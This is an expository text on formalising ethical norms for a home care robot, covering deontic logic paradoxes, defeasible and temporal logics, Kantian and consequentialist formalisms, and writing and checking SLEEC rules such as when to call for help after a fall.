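| A person who has fallen is lying down | She has slid down the cupboard and is sitting against it | She has not moved or spoken for a long time |
| Her chosen contact is still the right person | They quarrelled at Christmas | The robot cannot tell |
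| Waiting ten minutes does little harm | She takes blood thinners and has banged her head | Her medication list, if it is up to date |
| Whoever answers can get help to her | The contact is abroad and the front door is locked | The contact says so |
| The robot's presence does not change who visits | Her daughter has stopped coming on Sundays | The nurse asks |

The second column is the most useful because it has to describe something that could really happen. A woman who thinks it is 1985 gives the designer a case to test, which a general entry like "Speech recognition may be imperfect" does not. The designer should not fill in this column alone, because the woman knows about the quarrel and the nurse knows about the blood thinners.

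If the robot cannot detect that an assumption has failed, a person has to check. The robot could ask the woman every month whether she still wants it to ring the same contact, and the nurse could look at the medication list when she visits. When a case breaks an assumption, the designer can add a fact to the robot's description of the scene, change what the robot does, or leave the rule alone and record why.

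Some of these changes require more than adding another yes-or-no fact. The rule "Wait ten minutes before calling, unless she takes blood thinners and has hit her head" contains a length of time and an exception, so the designer needs a language that can express both.

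## Choosing a formal language

The rule about waiting ten minutes combines an obligation, a deadline and an exception. Standard deontic logic, the usual starting point for formalising norms, handles only the obligation properly. It is still the best place to begin, because most of the other languages came from attempts to fix its shortcomings.

### Obligation and ideal worlds

The example of the friend's car used part of this logic. To state all of it, write O for "it is obligatory that" (OB in that example), → for "if … then" and ∨ for "or". Standard deontic logic adds three principles to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them:

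1. O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If "if *p* then *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.
2. O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
3. If logic alone proves *p*, then O*p* is also a theorem.

All three hold if we read O*p* as "*p* is true in every ideal world". The ideal worlds are the acceptable ones from the car example, in which everybody meets every obligation. The second principle holds because, as before, there is always at least one such world. The third is odd because it makes it obligatory that the robot either calls or does not call, and it implies that obligations existed before any rational agents did. Logicians keep it mainly because it is mathematically convenient.

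### Call for help or switch off the lights

In 1941 Alf Ross noticed that an obligation to post a letter seems to imply an obligation to post it or burn it. The same problem arises for the care robot. Let *c* be "the robot calls for help" and *l* be "the robot switches off the lights".

1. O*c*. The robot ought to call for help.
2. *c* → (*c* ∨ *l*). If it calls, then it calls or switches off the lights. Logic alone proves this.
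3. O(*c* → (*c* ∨ *l*)), from line 2 by the third principle.
4. O*c* → O(*c* ∨ *l*), from line 3 by the first principle.
5. O(*c* ∨ *l*), from lines 1 and 4. The robot ought to call for help or switch off the lights.

A robot could fulfil this last obligation by leaving the woman on the floor in the dark.

Some logicians think the paradox rests on a confusion. The robot still has its original obligation, and switching off the lights does not meet it. Line 5 sounds wrong because nobody who knew the robot had to call would say something so much weaker. This is a fair answer if the robot must meet all its obligations. It is less reassuring if an engineer has the robot report what proportion of its obligations it has met, since a robot that only switches off the lights would score 50%.

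The steps from line 2 to line 4 work for any two statements where the first implies the second, and they lead to worse conclusions in other cases. Suppose the robot ought to help the woman who has fallen. "The robot helps the woman who has fallen" is equivalent to "the robot helps her and she has fallen", which implies that she has fallen. By the same steps, it ought to be the case that she has fallen. Arthur Prior published the original version, about a Samaritan who helps a robbery victim, in 1958.

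Several logics block both results by giving up the pattern. For example, a logic can replace the ideal worlds with a list of what is obligatory, so that "call or switch off the lights" is obligatory only if it is on the list. But the pattern also lets us infer "return the car" from "return the car and have it back by noon", which is an inference we want. Without the pattern, the designer has to add such inferences back individually or find a weaker rule that allows only the ones we want.

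### The robot in the bedroom

Ross's paradox leads to a strange conclusion, but the logic stays consistent. Roderick Chisholm found a worse case in 1963. Suppose the woman has told the robot to stay out of her bedroom. If it goes in, it should announce itself, because a silent machine by the bed would frighten her. If it stays out, it should not announce itself, because that would also frighten her. One night an error in its map leads it into the bedroom. Let *e* be "the robot enters the bedroom" and *a* be "the robot announces itself".

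1. O¬*e*. It ought not to enter.
2. O(¬*e* → ¬*a*). It ought to be that if it does not enter, it does not announce itself.
3. *e* → O*a*. If it enters, it ought to announce itself.
4. *e*. It enters.

This situation is possible, but its formalization is contradictory. The first principle turns line 2 into O¬*e* → O¬*a*, which together with line 1 gives O¬*a*. Lines 3 and 4 give O*a*. The robot therefore ought to announce itself and ought not to, which the second principle rules out. In every ideal world, it would have to both announce itself and not announce itself. Since anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, a verification tool could then "prove" that the robot ought to do anything, including start a fire.

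Perhaps we translated the sentences badly. Lines 2 and 3 have different forms although the English sentences are alike, so we could give them the same form. If line 3 becomes O(*e* → *a*), it follows from line 1 alone. The robot never enters in an ideal world, so "if it enters, it announces itself" is trivially true there, as is "if it enters, it sings". If line 2 instead becomes ¬*e* → O¬*a*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. In both cases, one of the designer's norms becomes redundant.

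Dropping the second principle does not help much either, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. We could still derive both O*a* and O¬*a*, hence O(*a* & ¬*a*), and hence that everything is obligatory. We could also combine O¬*e* with O*a* to get O(¬*e* & *a*), which would require the robot to stay out of the bedroom and announce that it has come in.

A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the third norm, states what someone ought to do after breaking another obligation. Examples include obligations to apologize, pay a fine or give first aid after a mistake. A robot in a real house will make mistakes, so its designer needs a language that can express what the robot should do after making one.

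### Conditional obligation

The most direct repair is to write O(*q* | *p*) for "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*" and treat this as a basic expression. It needs more than a division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal, so logicians rank them. O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. For the bedroom, the ranking from best to worst might be:

1. The robot stays out and is silent.
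2. It stays out and announces itself.
3. It enters and announces itself.
4. It enters and is silent.

The best world overall is one where it stays out. Of the worlds where it stays out, the best has no announcement, and of the worlds where it enters, the best has one. All three norms are therefore true, and they are consistent with the fact that it entered. No norm is redundant either. Swapping the last two worlds would make only the third norm false, and swapping the first two would make only the second false.

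The drawback is that we can no longer infer "it ought to announce itself" from "it entered" and "given that it enters, it ought to announce itself". Without that inference, the robot has a conditional norm but no instruction to act on. Logicians who favour this approach usually allow the inference when nobody can now change the fact in question. Once the robot has entered, the worlds where it stayed out are no longer possible, and it announces itself in the best of the remaining worlds, so it ought to announce itself.

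Allowing the step for every fact would be a mistake, as James Forrester's 1984 example of the gentle murderer shows. Suppose that if a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to do it gently, and that he is going to kill her. The step would imply that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still not kill her at all. Likewise, a robot that plans to enter the bedroom should conclude that it ought to change its plan, not that it ought to prepare an announcement.

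José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead use two kinds of obligation, ideal and actual. The robot's ideal obligation is to stay out and say nothing, but now that it has gone in, its actual obligation is to speak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, since there are only ordinary obligations that apply at different times. It also objects that it is unclear which kind is supposed to guide action. The second objection seems less serious for a robot than for a person, because the designer can have the actual obligation control what the robot does and use the ideal one to log that the robot broke a rule.

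### Rules with exceptions

None of this yet handles the case of the woman's blood thinners. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from some facts still follows when we add more, but what everyday norms require can change with new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child starts choking. The promise still counts for something, but the child's need overrides it. Standard deontic logic cannot represent one obligation overriding another.

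Defeasible logics allow a new fact to cancel a conclusion. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe ethical rules as default rules, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions, and recommend answer set programming, which has them built in. A rule in such a program has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The conclusion holds if the plain conditions are true and the program can safely assume that the conditions marked "not" are false. The waiting rule could look like this:

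- wait ← fallen, answering, not urgent
- urgent ← blood_thinners, hit_head
- call ← urgent

The condition "urgent" is a defeater, a stated circumstance that sets a rule aside or replaces it with another response. Suppose the robot has recorded that the woman has fallen, is answering and takes blood thinners. The program derives that the robot should wait. Then she mentions that she banged her head on the cupboard. The program derives "urgent", drops "wait" and derives that the robot should call.

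What we give up is permanence. A proof that the robot should wait is good only until the next fact arrives. There is also a trap in the word "not". Until somebody reports a blow to the head, the program treats her head as uninjured, though the robot may simply not have seen how she fell. The designer could change the second line to

urgent ← blood_thinners, not head_ok,

where "head_ok" needs positive evidence. Now the robot calls when it does not know. The two programs are equally good as logic, and the choice between them is a moral decision about which mistake is worse.

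The ten minutes need something else again. Standard deontic logic can mention a deadline only inside an unanalysed symbol, as *n* stood for "the car is back by noon", so it cannot work out that a call within five minutes is also a call within ten. Temporal logic can. With G for "always" and F≤10 for "at some point in the next ten minutes", a designer can write

G(fallen → F≤10(call ∨ up)),

meaning that whenever the woman has fallen, within ten minutes either the robot calls or she is up again. The formula describes what happens, however, and contains no "ought". Someone has to adopt it as a specification, and if the robot misses the deadline, the formula is simply false and gives no guidance about the eleventh minute. The designer needs another formula for that.

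### Who has to do it

Suppose the woman says she does not want an ambulance. Let *m* be "an ambulance comes". Standard deontic logic offers only O¬*m*, which leaves out the robot. A logic of agency adds an operator for bringing something about. Writing BA *m* for "the robot brings it about that *m*", the designer can distinguish two instructions:

- O¬BA *m*: the robot must not bring an ambulance.
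- O BA¬*m*: the robot must make sure that no ambulance comes.

Under the first, the robot doesn't phone but the neighbour may, while under the second, the robot should stop the neighbour from phoning. The woman may well have meant only the first, and confusing the two could be fatal.

Agency operators also let researchers compare whole codes of conduct. Dyoub and colleagues describe a hospital example in which two artificial agents look after two patients, one on life support and the other in need of very expensive pain medication. Under a harsh utilitarian code, the agents end the first patient's life support to provide organs for five people and delay the second patient's drugs to save money. The most benevolent code forbids both. The researchers formalised several such codes in a logic of agency and used Athena, a program that helps people construct proofs, to work out the consequences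 of each. If the reasoning failed, the agents were to stop and ask a human. People still had to judge which results were acceptable.

Putting O in front of an agency operator brings back a problem with ideal worlds, which John Horty illustrated with a bet. You have $5, which you can keep or gamble. If you gamble, you end up with either $10 or nothing. The best worlds are those in which you win, and you gamble in all of them. So it ought to be that you gamble, although the example gives you no good reason to. By the same reasoning, if the robot could tug at the woman's arm, it ought to do so because it pulls her up unharmed in the best world, even though tugging might dislocate her shoulder.

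Horty concluded that "it ought to be that the agent does this" does not imply "the agent ought to do this". To determine what the agent ought to do, we compare its available actions across everything that might result from each. This gives more sensible answers, but we can no longer simply look at the ideal worlds and copy them. Stenseke found in a survey that richer logics also tend to take more computation.

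### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

The logics described so far attach "obligatory" or "forbidden" to a description of what happens or of who brings it about. If two people do exactly the same thing, the same formulas are true of both. If one company cuts pollution because it ought to and another because it wants good publicity, both have met the obligation O BA *p*. A surgeon and a murderer may both cut someone with a knife. We could give their acts different names, but then we would be drawing the moral distinction ourselves before applying the logic.

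The Formula of the Universal Law Logic, from *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026), represents an action together with its purpose. It is based on Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim you could will everyone to follow. A maxim pairs an action with a purpose, which Olson writes as For(action, purpose). Philosophers disagree about what makes a maxim impossible to will for everyone. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who look for a practical contradiction. On this test, an action is permissible if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

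Olson's main example is a woman called Karli who wants money to travel. She considers promising to repay her friend Jan without intending to. The maxim is

For(Karli makes a false promise to Jan, Karli has travel money).

To turn it into a universal law, the logic replaces the names with variables. The result is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Karli also knows three facts about the world:

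- B1: Someone else wants travel money too.
- B2: A promise to repay gets you money only if the other person believes it.
- B3: People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Olson assumes that a rational agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, does not will its opposite, and regards the action in a maxim as a cause of its purpose. The proof is as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, she therefore wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
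2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills that her false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills her own maxim, so she wills that the same promise does get her the money.
5. She cannot rationally will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

Nobody gave the program a rule that lying is wrong, which makes the result impressive. The surgeon passes the same test, because operating on a consenting patient would still save the patient's life if every surgeon did it.

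However, this proof doesn't need the universal law. In Olson's logic, acting on the maxim implies that Karli makes a false promise. By B3, that one false promise is enough to stop everybody believing promises, and by B2 she then gets no money. But the maxim also implies that her promise causes her to get the money, which is a contradiction, and we reached it without imagining anyone else's behaviour. But B3 is false, since liars often do get their money, and trust would collapse only if there were many lies. Olson acknowledges that practices like promising survive occasional failures, and plans to add words such as "few" and "most". With those, Karli's lie alone would no longer stop everybody believing promises, so the proof would need the universal law, although B1 would also have to say that many people want travel money.

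Olson also proves that it is impermissible to never help others in order to have more leisure, because nobody could live without some help. In this logic, an action is obligatory if doing the opposite for the same purpose is impermissible, so Karli ought to help somebody *in order to have leisure*. That looks odd in a logic meant to capture acting for the right reasons, and Kant would not have recognised it as the duty to help.

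The test also depends on how someone describes the action. Olson notes that "murdering Jan" fails, but "destroying a collection of cells" might pass even if both phrases describe the same act. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

Even so, the idea of a universal law suits robots in a way it does not suit people, because imagining that every identical machine follows a rule comes close to predicting what will happen. Suppose a designer wants the care robot to say "I won't call anyone" to keep the woman calm while it calls. If one nurse did this once, it might work. But a manufacturer would install the same behaviour in every robot it sells, and once people found out, no one would believe any of them.

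### Writing morality as numbers

The designer could give every outcome a number instead of using words like "ought", and have the robot choose the action with the highest expected total. Dyoub and colleagues describe an early program called JEREMY that chose the action producing the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected.

Degrees and risks are easier to express in numbers than in logics of obligation. Suppose an unwanted call counts as 1 unit of harm and leaving a serious injury untreated counts as 200. If the chance that the woman is seriously hurt is *q*, leaving her does 200*q* units of harm on average, so the robot should call when *q* is above 0.5%. This gives a threshold for how much danger is enough, which "respect her refusal unless her life is in danger" left unspecified. But the threshold depends entirely on the ratio of 200 to 1, and a designer who wrote 50 instead of 200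 would get a threshold of 2%.

This language seems suited to people who judge actions by their consequences, but many philosophers think it can also express the view that overriding a refusal is wrong whatever happens. The standard method, which James Dreier described and philosophers call consequentialising, is to count whatever a theory treats as relevant as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, this consequence outweighs all others. The designer could likewise add "the robot overrode a refusal" to the list of outcomes and give it a penalty of a million. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* cites Dreier, Douglas Portmore and Martin Peterson among those who argue that the method works for every plausible moral theory.

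Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that not every possible moral theory can be restated as "maximise the good". If every theory could be, the slogan would rule nothing out and mean only that right actions are right. Brown therefore identifies three conditions a theory must meet for some ranking of possible worlds to reproduce its verdicts: agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance. Each condition has different implications for someone programming a robot.

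Agent neutrality requires one ranking for everybody. Suppose the robot could prevent two other robots from lying by telling one lie itself. A shared ranking that counts lies as bad favours telling the lie, but many people think the robot should not lie. Some philosophers let the ranking differ from agent to agent, so that each agent's own lies count as worst from its point of view. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that even agent-neutral value is consistent with a constraint against lying to prevent more lies. An engineer can give this robot its own ranking without settling this debate.

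The condition about dilemmas is harder to avoid. When there are finitely many options, at least one has the highest number, so at least one counts as right. Someone who believes that both calling and not calling would wrong the woman cannot express this by maximising a number. Standard deontic logic cannot express it either, because of its second principle.

The remaining condition, dominance, concerns how verdicts fit together from one choice to another. If the robot can only leave the woman alone or call an ambulance, both may be permissible. If it can also ring the neighbour, calling an ambulance becomes needlessly intrusive and therefore wrong, but leaving her alone is still permissible. Many people might find this view reasonable, but it is hard to fit into a single ranking. The first verdict ranks leaving her alone and calling an ambulance equally. If ringing the neighbour is better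 than calling an ambulance, it must also be better than leaving her alone, which would make leaving her alone wrong. A defender of the ranking could reply that calling an ambulance *when the neighbour was available* is a different outcome from calling one when the neighbour was not. That works, but the more of the situation we include in the outcome, the less we say by calling the theory maximising.

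A formal representation that reproduces all of a moral theory's verdicts may still lose the theory's reasons for them. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, points out that consequentialism is compelling because it considers only outcomes and so treats killing and letting die alike. Counting killing as a worse outcome gives up what made the view attractive. This matters if we want to understand morality, but less if we only want a robot to behave well.

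Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a representation that keeps more of the reasons. They show that each moral theory in a very large class can be described by stating which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. These properties need not be consequences, and they can depend on the situation as well as the option. In Wolfgang Schwarz's example, whether it is polite to take a biscuit depends on the situation and not on the biscuit. Likewise, ringing the daughter is the same option on two evenings, but its properties differ because her mother has just said no on only one of them.

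With this representation we can distinguish two designers whose robots always behave identically. One cares about refusals in themselves, and the other cares only about distress and thinks a refusal is a perfect sign of it. A complete list of what is right and wrong does not determine the theory behind it, which Dietrich and List call the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. Their representation would show the difference between the designers, which a table of total scores would hide, so the woman could tell the second designer that he had misunderstood her.

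### Which limits belong to every formal language?

Some limits disappear when we change the formal language. For example, standard deontic logic assumes that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so it cannot represent a matter that the rules do not cover. Adding an operator for "according to these rules" solves this. The designer can then deny that, according to the rules, ringing the neighbour is obligatory, and separately deny that it is forbidden and that it is optional according to the rules. It can still be true, according to the rules, that ringing her is one of the three, because the rules may leave open which. The designer can have the robot ask somebody when it finds such a gap.

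Incomparable values are a specific problem for formal languages that use numbers. Suppose the woman is deciding whether to stay at home with the robot or move near her daughter, and neither option seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly nicer kitchen in the new flat should make moving better, but it doesn't. So neither option is better, and they aren't equal. But given any two ordinary numbers, either they are equal or one is greater. The usual ranking behind conditional obligation has the same defect, because it assumes that for any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other.

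A formal language does not have to rank every pair of options. A designer can score privacy and safety separately and call one option better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If one option is better on privacy and the other on safety, neither is better overall. The language can then express that the two are incomparable, but this does not determine which one the robot should choose. A person who finds two options incomparable has the same problem.

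Concepts like "cruel" raise a different difficulty because calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. A designer can write a predicate Cruel(*x*) and a rule that forbids whatever is cruel, but the logic would be the same if the predicate were named Purple(*x*), so someone has to specify when it applies. The designer might try "causes suffering on purpose", but this includes a painful injection and excludes a robot that, without meaning any harm, reminds a widow every morning to set the table for one. Philosophers dispute whether any description without moral terms could pick out exactly the cruel acts. Those who doubt it, for reasons close to the uncodifiability argument, think you have to share the moral outlook to see what the cases have in common.

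Open-ended terms are similar but need not be moral. The woman tells the robot to let nobody in at night except family. She may not have considered whether that includes her son's former wife, who still visits every Sunday. If she hasn't, translating her instruction more accurately won't settle the question. A designer can put "family" into any of the languages in this section and list the people it covers, but the designer then decides in advance cases that the woman left open.

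These last two limits do apply to every formal language, since its exact rules cover only the relations between symbols and whatever meanings someone has assigned to them. English has no definition of "cruel" that settles every case either, but its speakers can discuss a new case and extend the word's use. A designer can keep some of that flexibility by leaving "cruel" undefined in the rules, having a person, or perhaps a trained model, decide when it applies, and using the logic only to work out what follows from that judgement.

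### Do the paradoxes count against formal ethics?

A formal ethicist might see the history above as a success. Chisholm's paradox revealed a puzzle that people had missed in thousands of years of reasoning about broken promises. It led to conditional obligation, which showed that "if you do wrong, you ought to…" is not an ordinary conditional. Ross's paradox led to logics for analyzing exactly what an instruction demands. *Reactive standard deontic logic* keeps the ideal worlds, adds switches that open or close the paths between them, and handles several versions of Chisholm's case without contradiction.

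This is largely right, but how people found the mistakes also matters. Chisholm's case produces a contradiction, which a computer can detect, but Ross's case does not. In standard deontic logic, the obligation to call or switch off the lights follows from the obligation to call, and only someone with a sense of what obligations are would object. Someone testing a robot's rules therefore has to examine their consequences as well as check that they are consistent.

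The repairs have not produced one logic that does everything. Input/output logic treats norms as rules for turning facts into obligations. This avoids the question of whether a norm can be true or false and makes it easy to derive what the robot should do now, but it is unclear how to combine the logic with logics of knowledge or agency, or how to put one obligation inside another. Paul McNamara's logic can distinguish what you must do from what you ought to do, and both from the least you can do, but it has twelve categories instead of the usual three, and a version that includes praise and blame has eighty-four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deontic logic has solved some of its problems and still has many left.

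No single language is enough for the care robot. The designer could use rules with exceptions for the fall and the blood thinners, temporal logic for the ten minutes, and an agency operator so that "no ambulance" is not interpreted as an order to stop the neighbour. She should use numbers only where she can defend them to the woman. She also has to check that the parts make sense together.

| Language | What it can say | What it cannot say | When to choose it |
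|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | That something is obligatory, permitted or forbidden | What to do after breaking a rule; that one duty overrides another | A few duties that never conflict |
| Conditional obligation | What is best once something has gone wrong | What to do now, unless it is clear which facts nobody can change | Recovering from mistakes |
| Rules with exceptions | Defaults, defeaters and priorities | Anything that is sure to survive a new fact | Norms with a short list of exceptions |
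| Temporal logic | Order and deadlines | That something ought to happen, as opposed to happening | Checking a robot's behaviour over time |
| Logics of agency | Who must bring something about or leave it alone | Why they do it | Several people or machines could act |
| Formula of the Universal Law Logic | Whether an action would still serve its purpose if everyone did it | "Most" and "few"; which description of the act is the right one | Examining a policy, such as deceiving users, that many copies of a machine would share |
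| Numerical utility | Degrees, risks and trade-offs | Incomparable values; real dilemmas; the reasons behind a total | Setting a threshold of risk with numbers someone can defend |

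## Writing the rules and checking them

SLEEC rules can express everything in the rule about waiting ten minutes: the obligation, the deadline and the exception. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and people write the rules in a restricted form of English that a computer can check. The designer's rule might become:

when HumanOnFloor and answering then not CallEmergencySupport within 10 min, unless (bloodThinners and hitHead) then CallEmergencySupport within 2 min.

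Here "within 2 min" sets a deadline for the call, while "not … within 10 min" forbids the call for ten minutes.

Calinescu and colleagues set out a five-stage process for building a robot that follows norms. Engineers list what the robot can do, a mixed group of people agree on rules, software checks the rules for faults, engineers build them into the robot, and software verifies a model of the robot against them. If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one or gives up.

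### From capabilities to rules

The first stage produces a list of events and measures. An event happens at an instant, like HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport. A measure is a value the robot can look up, like humanAssents, which is true if the woman agrees to a call. The list already raises moral questions. A camera that can spot a fall can also film visitors, so privacy norms apply. A robot with a duty of care also needs a way to contact people.

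In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others start from principles such as autonomy and choose a proxy for each one, in this case assent. They connect the proxy to something on the list and then write rules of the following form, where square brackets mark the optional parts:

when *event* [and *condition*] then *response* [within *time*] [unless *condition* [then *other response*]]

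Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the care robot:

- R1: when MealTime then InformUser within 10 min, unless userOccupied then RemindLater
- R2: when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 min
- R3: when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min, unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 min

The part after "unless" is a defeater. If its condition is true and it has no response of its own, the rule requires nothing.

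A rule can have several defeaters, and researchers disagree about how to read them. Suppose the designer writes that after a fall the robot should call emergency support, unless the woman refuses, then ring her contact, unless the contact is away, then ring the neighbour. The woman falls and wants emergency support, but her contact is away. Calinescu and colleagues apply the last defeater whose condition is true, so the robot rings the neighbour. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a tool in which a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones are also true, so the robot calls emergency support, as the designer intended.

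She can get the same result in the first version by putting curly brackets around the part about the contact, but she has to know that she needs them. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in its full account of the language.

The second reading can also cause trouble. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. If a patient stops exercising early, the robot encourages him. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he is, and if he also has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The robot therefore encourages a patient in pain before it alerts a nurse. De Sanctis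 and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and leave severe problems to other parts of the robot's software.

### Four kinds of fault

In the third stage, software looks for faults in the rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines these faults in terms of traces. A trace is a list of events with their times and the values of the measures, and a set of rules allows some traces and excludes others.

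| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, no way of continuing obeys all the rules | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and must not open them for 40 minutes after one |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow any new traces | "Call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm", when R2 already requires a call within 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people have listed as bad | Under R1 to R3 alone, the robot may film the woman on the floor and send the video to her neighbours |
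| Over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude something that people have listed as part of the robot's purpose | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, but it should stay with the user for 30 |

In the last example, the robot has to leave by the 25th minute at the latest.

The conflict about the curtains arises with every request, so anyone who tests the robot will notice it. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict. Situational conflicts arise only in particular circumstances and are much easier to miss.

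Two tools do most of this checking. One translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for processes that run over time, and compares the rules in pairs. The other, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set into a version of first-order logic and can find faults that involve three or more rules. For example, suppose one rule requires the robot to signal when someone asks for the curtains to be open, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule, which requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, is redundant given both of these rules but not given either one alone.

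A computer can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs people to say what they are afraid of and what the robot is for, so no tool will report the video if nobody has thought of it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and quote Alan Turing's view that no rules could cover every conceivable set of circumstances.

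### A fire during a refusal

R2 and R3 conflict. Suppose the robot finds the woman on the floor at 12:00 and she refuses help. R3 forbids a call to emergency support until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm goes off, and R2 requires a call by 12:03. The robot will break one of the rules whatever it does. If the alarm had gone off at 12:03, the robot could have obeyed both by calling between 12:04 and 12:05. The conflict therefore arises when the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the refused call. (Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules gives a four-minute ban, which these times follow, but their discussion of the conflict gives three.)

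They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at 12:00, the robot can then call between 12:01 and 12:02, so the conflict disappears. But the ban also becomes shorter when there is no fire, so the robot has to respect the woman's refusal for only one minute instead of four. The change doesn't work very well for fires either, since the robot may still have to wait up to a minute while the kitchen burns.

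An exception for fire would avoid both problems, but it is slightly awkward to write because, in Feng and colleagues' semantics, the robot reads its measures when the rule is triggered. Adding "unless there is smoke" to R3 would therefore help only if the smoke came before the fall. The designer could instead split CallEmergencySupport into CallFireBrigade and CallAmbulance and have the refusal block only the ambulance. The two rules would then share no response, and the refusal's four-minute period could stay unchanged.

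Mirani and colleagues repair a similar fault this way. In their example, a nursing-home robot must not open a window in freezing weather, but must open it when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed. These rules are consistent because the robot can follow both on a warm day, but they are impossible to implement because a resident can ask on a freezing one. The tool reports the problem with an example, and the repaired rule requires the robot to open the window on request only when it is not freezing outside. This changes the rule only in the case that caused the conflict. The tool then finds that a robot could follow the revised rules in all circumstances, and generates 13 tests for it.

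Some conflicts cannot be repaired this way. The 2026 paper *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a user who asks a system to stop monitoring vital signs and does not consent to it alerting anyone, although the assessed risk is high. This conflict is itself the moral question, but a checker reports it in the same way as the clash between a refusal and a smoke alarm, so someone has to recognise that it needs a different kind of discussion.

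### A person who cannot answer

R3 has a second, worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the robot treats her silence as a refusal. It must then leave her without help for four minutes, and nothing requires it to call after that. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restrictiveness, since calling for help when someone lies unresponsive on the floor is one of the robot's main purposes.

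The repair needs a new measure, userResponsive. The robot can ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response, which means the engineers have to go back to the first stage and add this ability. With both repairs, the rule becomes:

R3′: when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min, unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 min

This is much better, because the robot now has to call for the unconscious woman. But R3′ still has a gap. If she answers and refuses, then for one minute the robot must not call. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot could call after 61 seconds or never. If she refuses at 12:00 and loses consciousness at 12:03, R3′ allows the robot to leave her there all night, unless it detects the fall again.

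She might also change her mind. If she says no and then, ten seconds later, "actually, yes, call someone", the ban still lasts another 50 seconds, because the robot read her answer when the rule took effect. Under the original R3, she would have waited almost four minutes.

LEGOS-SLEEC could find the first gap if somebody listed "she refuses, and an hour later the robot has contacted nobody" as a concern. The designer could then replace the silence after a refusal with a duty, such as ringing the chosen contact within a minute. The designer could also add "otherwise RingNeighbour", using the language's "otherwise" keyword to give the robot a fallback if it misses the deadline. The designer would still have to decide how long a refusal should last, because a checker cannot determine that.

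### Building the rules into the robot

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each event and measure to real sensors and software. They also train the robot on labelled examples of falls with and without assent, and add guardrails, which are programs that check each action before the robot takes it and block any that would break a rule. A smoke alarm overrides Calinescu and colleagues' guardrail for refusals. With this exception for fire, the ban could have stayed at four minutes.

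They describe the same guardrail as preventing a call unless the woman assents. This is probably shorthand, but an engineer who took it literally would bring back the fault that R3′ had just removed, because the robot could not call when the woman is unconscious and cannot assent.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, suggest a way to keep the code close to the rules. For each rule, a programmer writes one piece of code for the normal response and another for each exception. A separate program monitors the circumstances and switches between these pieces. They do not report any tests. De Sanctis and colleagues did test their rehabilitation robot's rules, in simulation and on a real robot. A program running alongside the robot's own software enforced the rules during operation with negligible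 delay, and they could add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest.

### A call that comes a minute late

The last stage is verification. Engineers draw the robot's control software as a diagram in a language called RoboChart. A tool turns the diagram into a tock-CSP model, and a model checker searches for a trace that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a design in which the engineers had inadvertently given priority to finishing the current task. The checker finds this trace, in which each "tock" is a minute:

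| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the woman on the floor while fetching ingredients for her meal |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It registers that she assents and calls emergency support |

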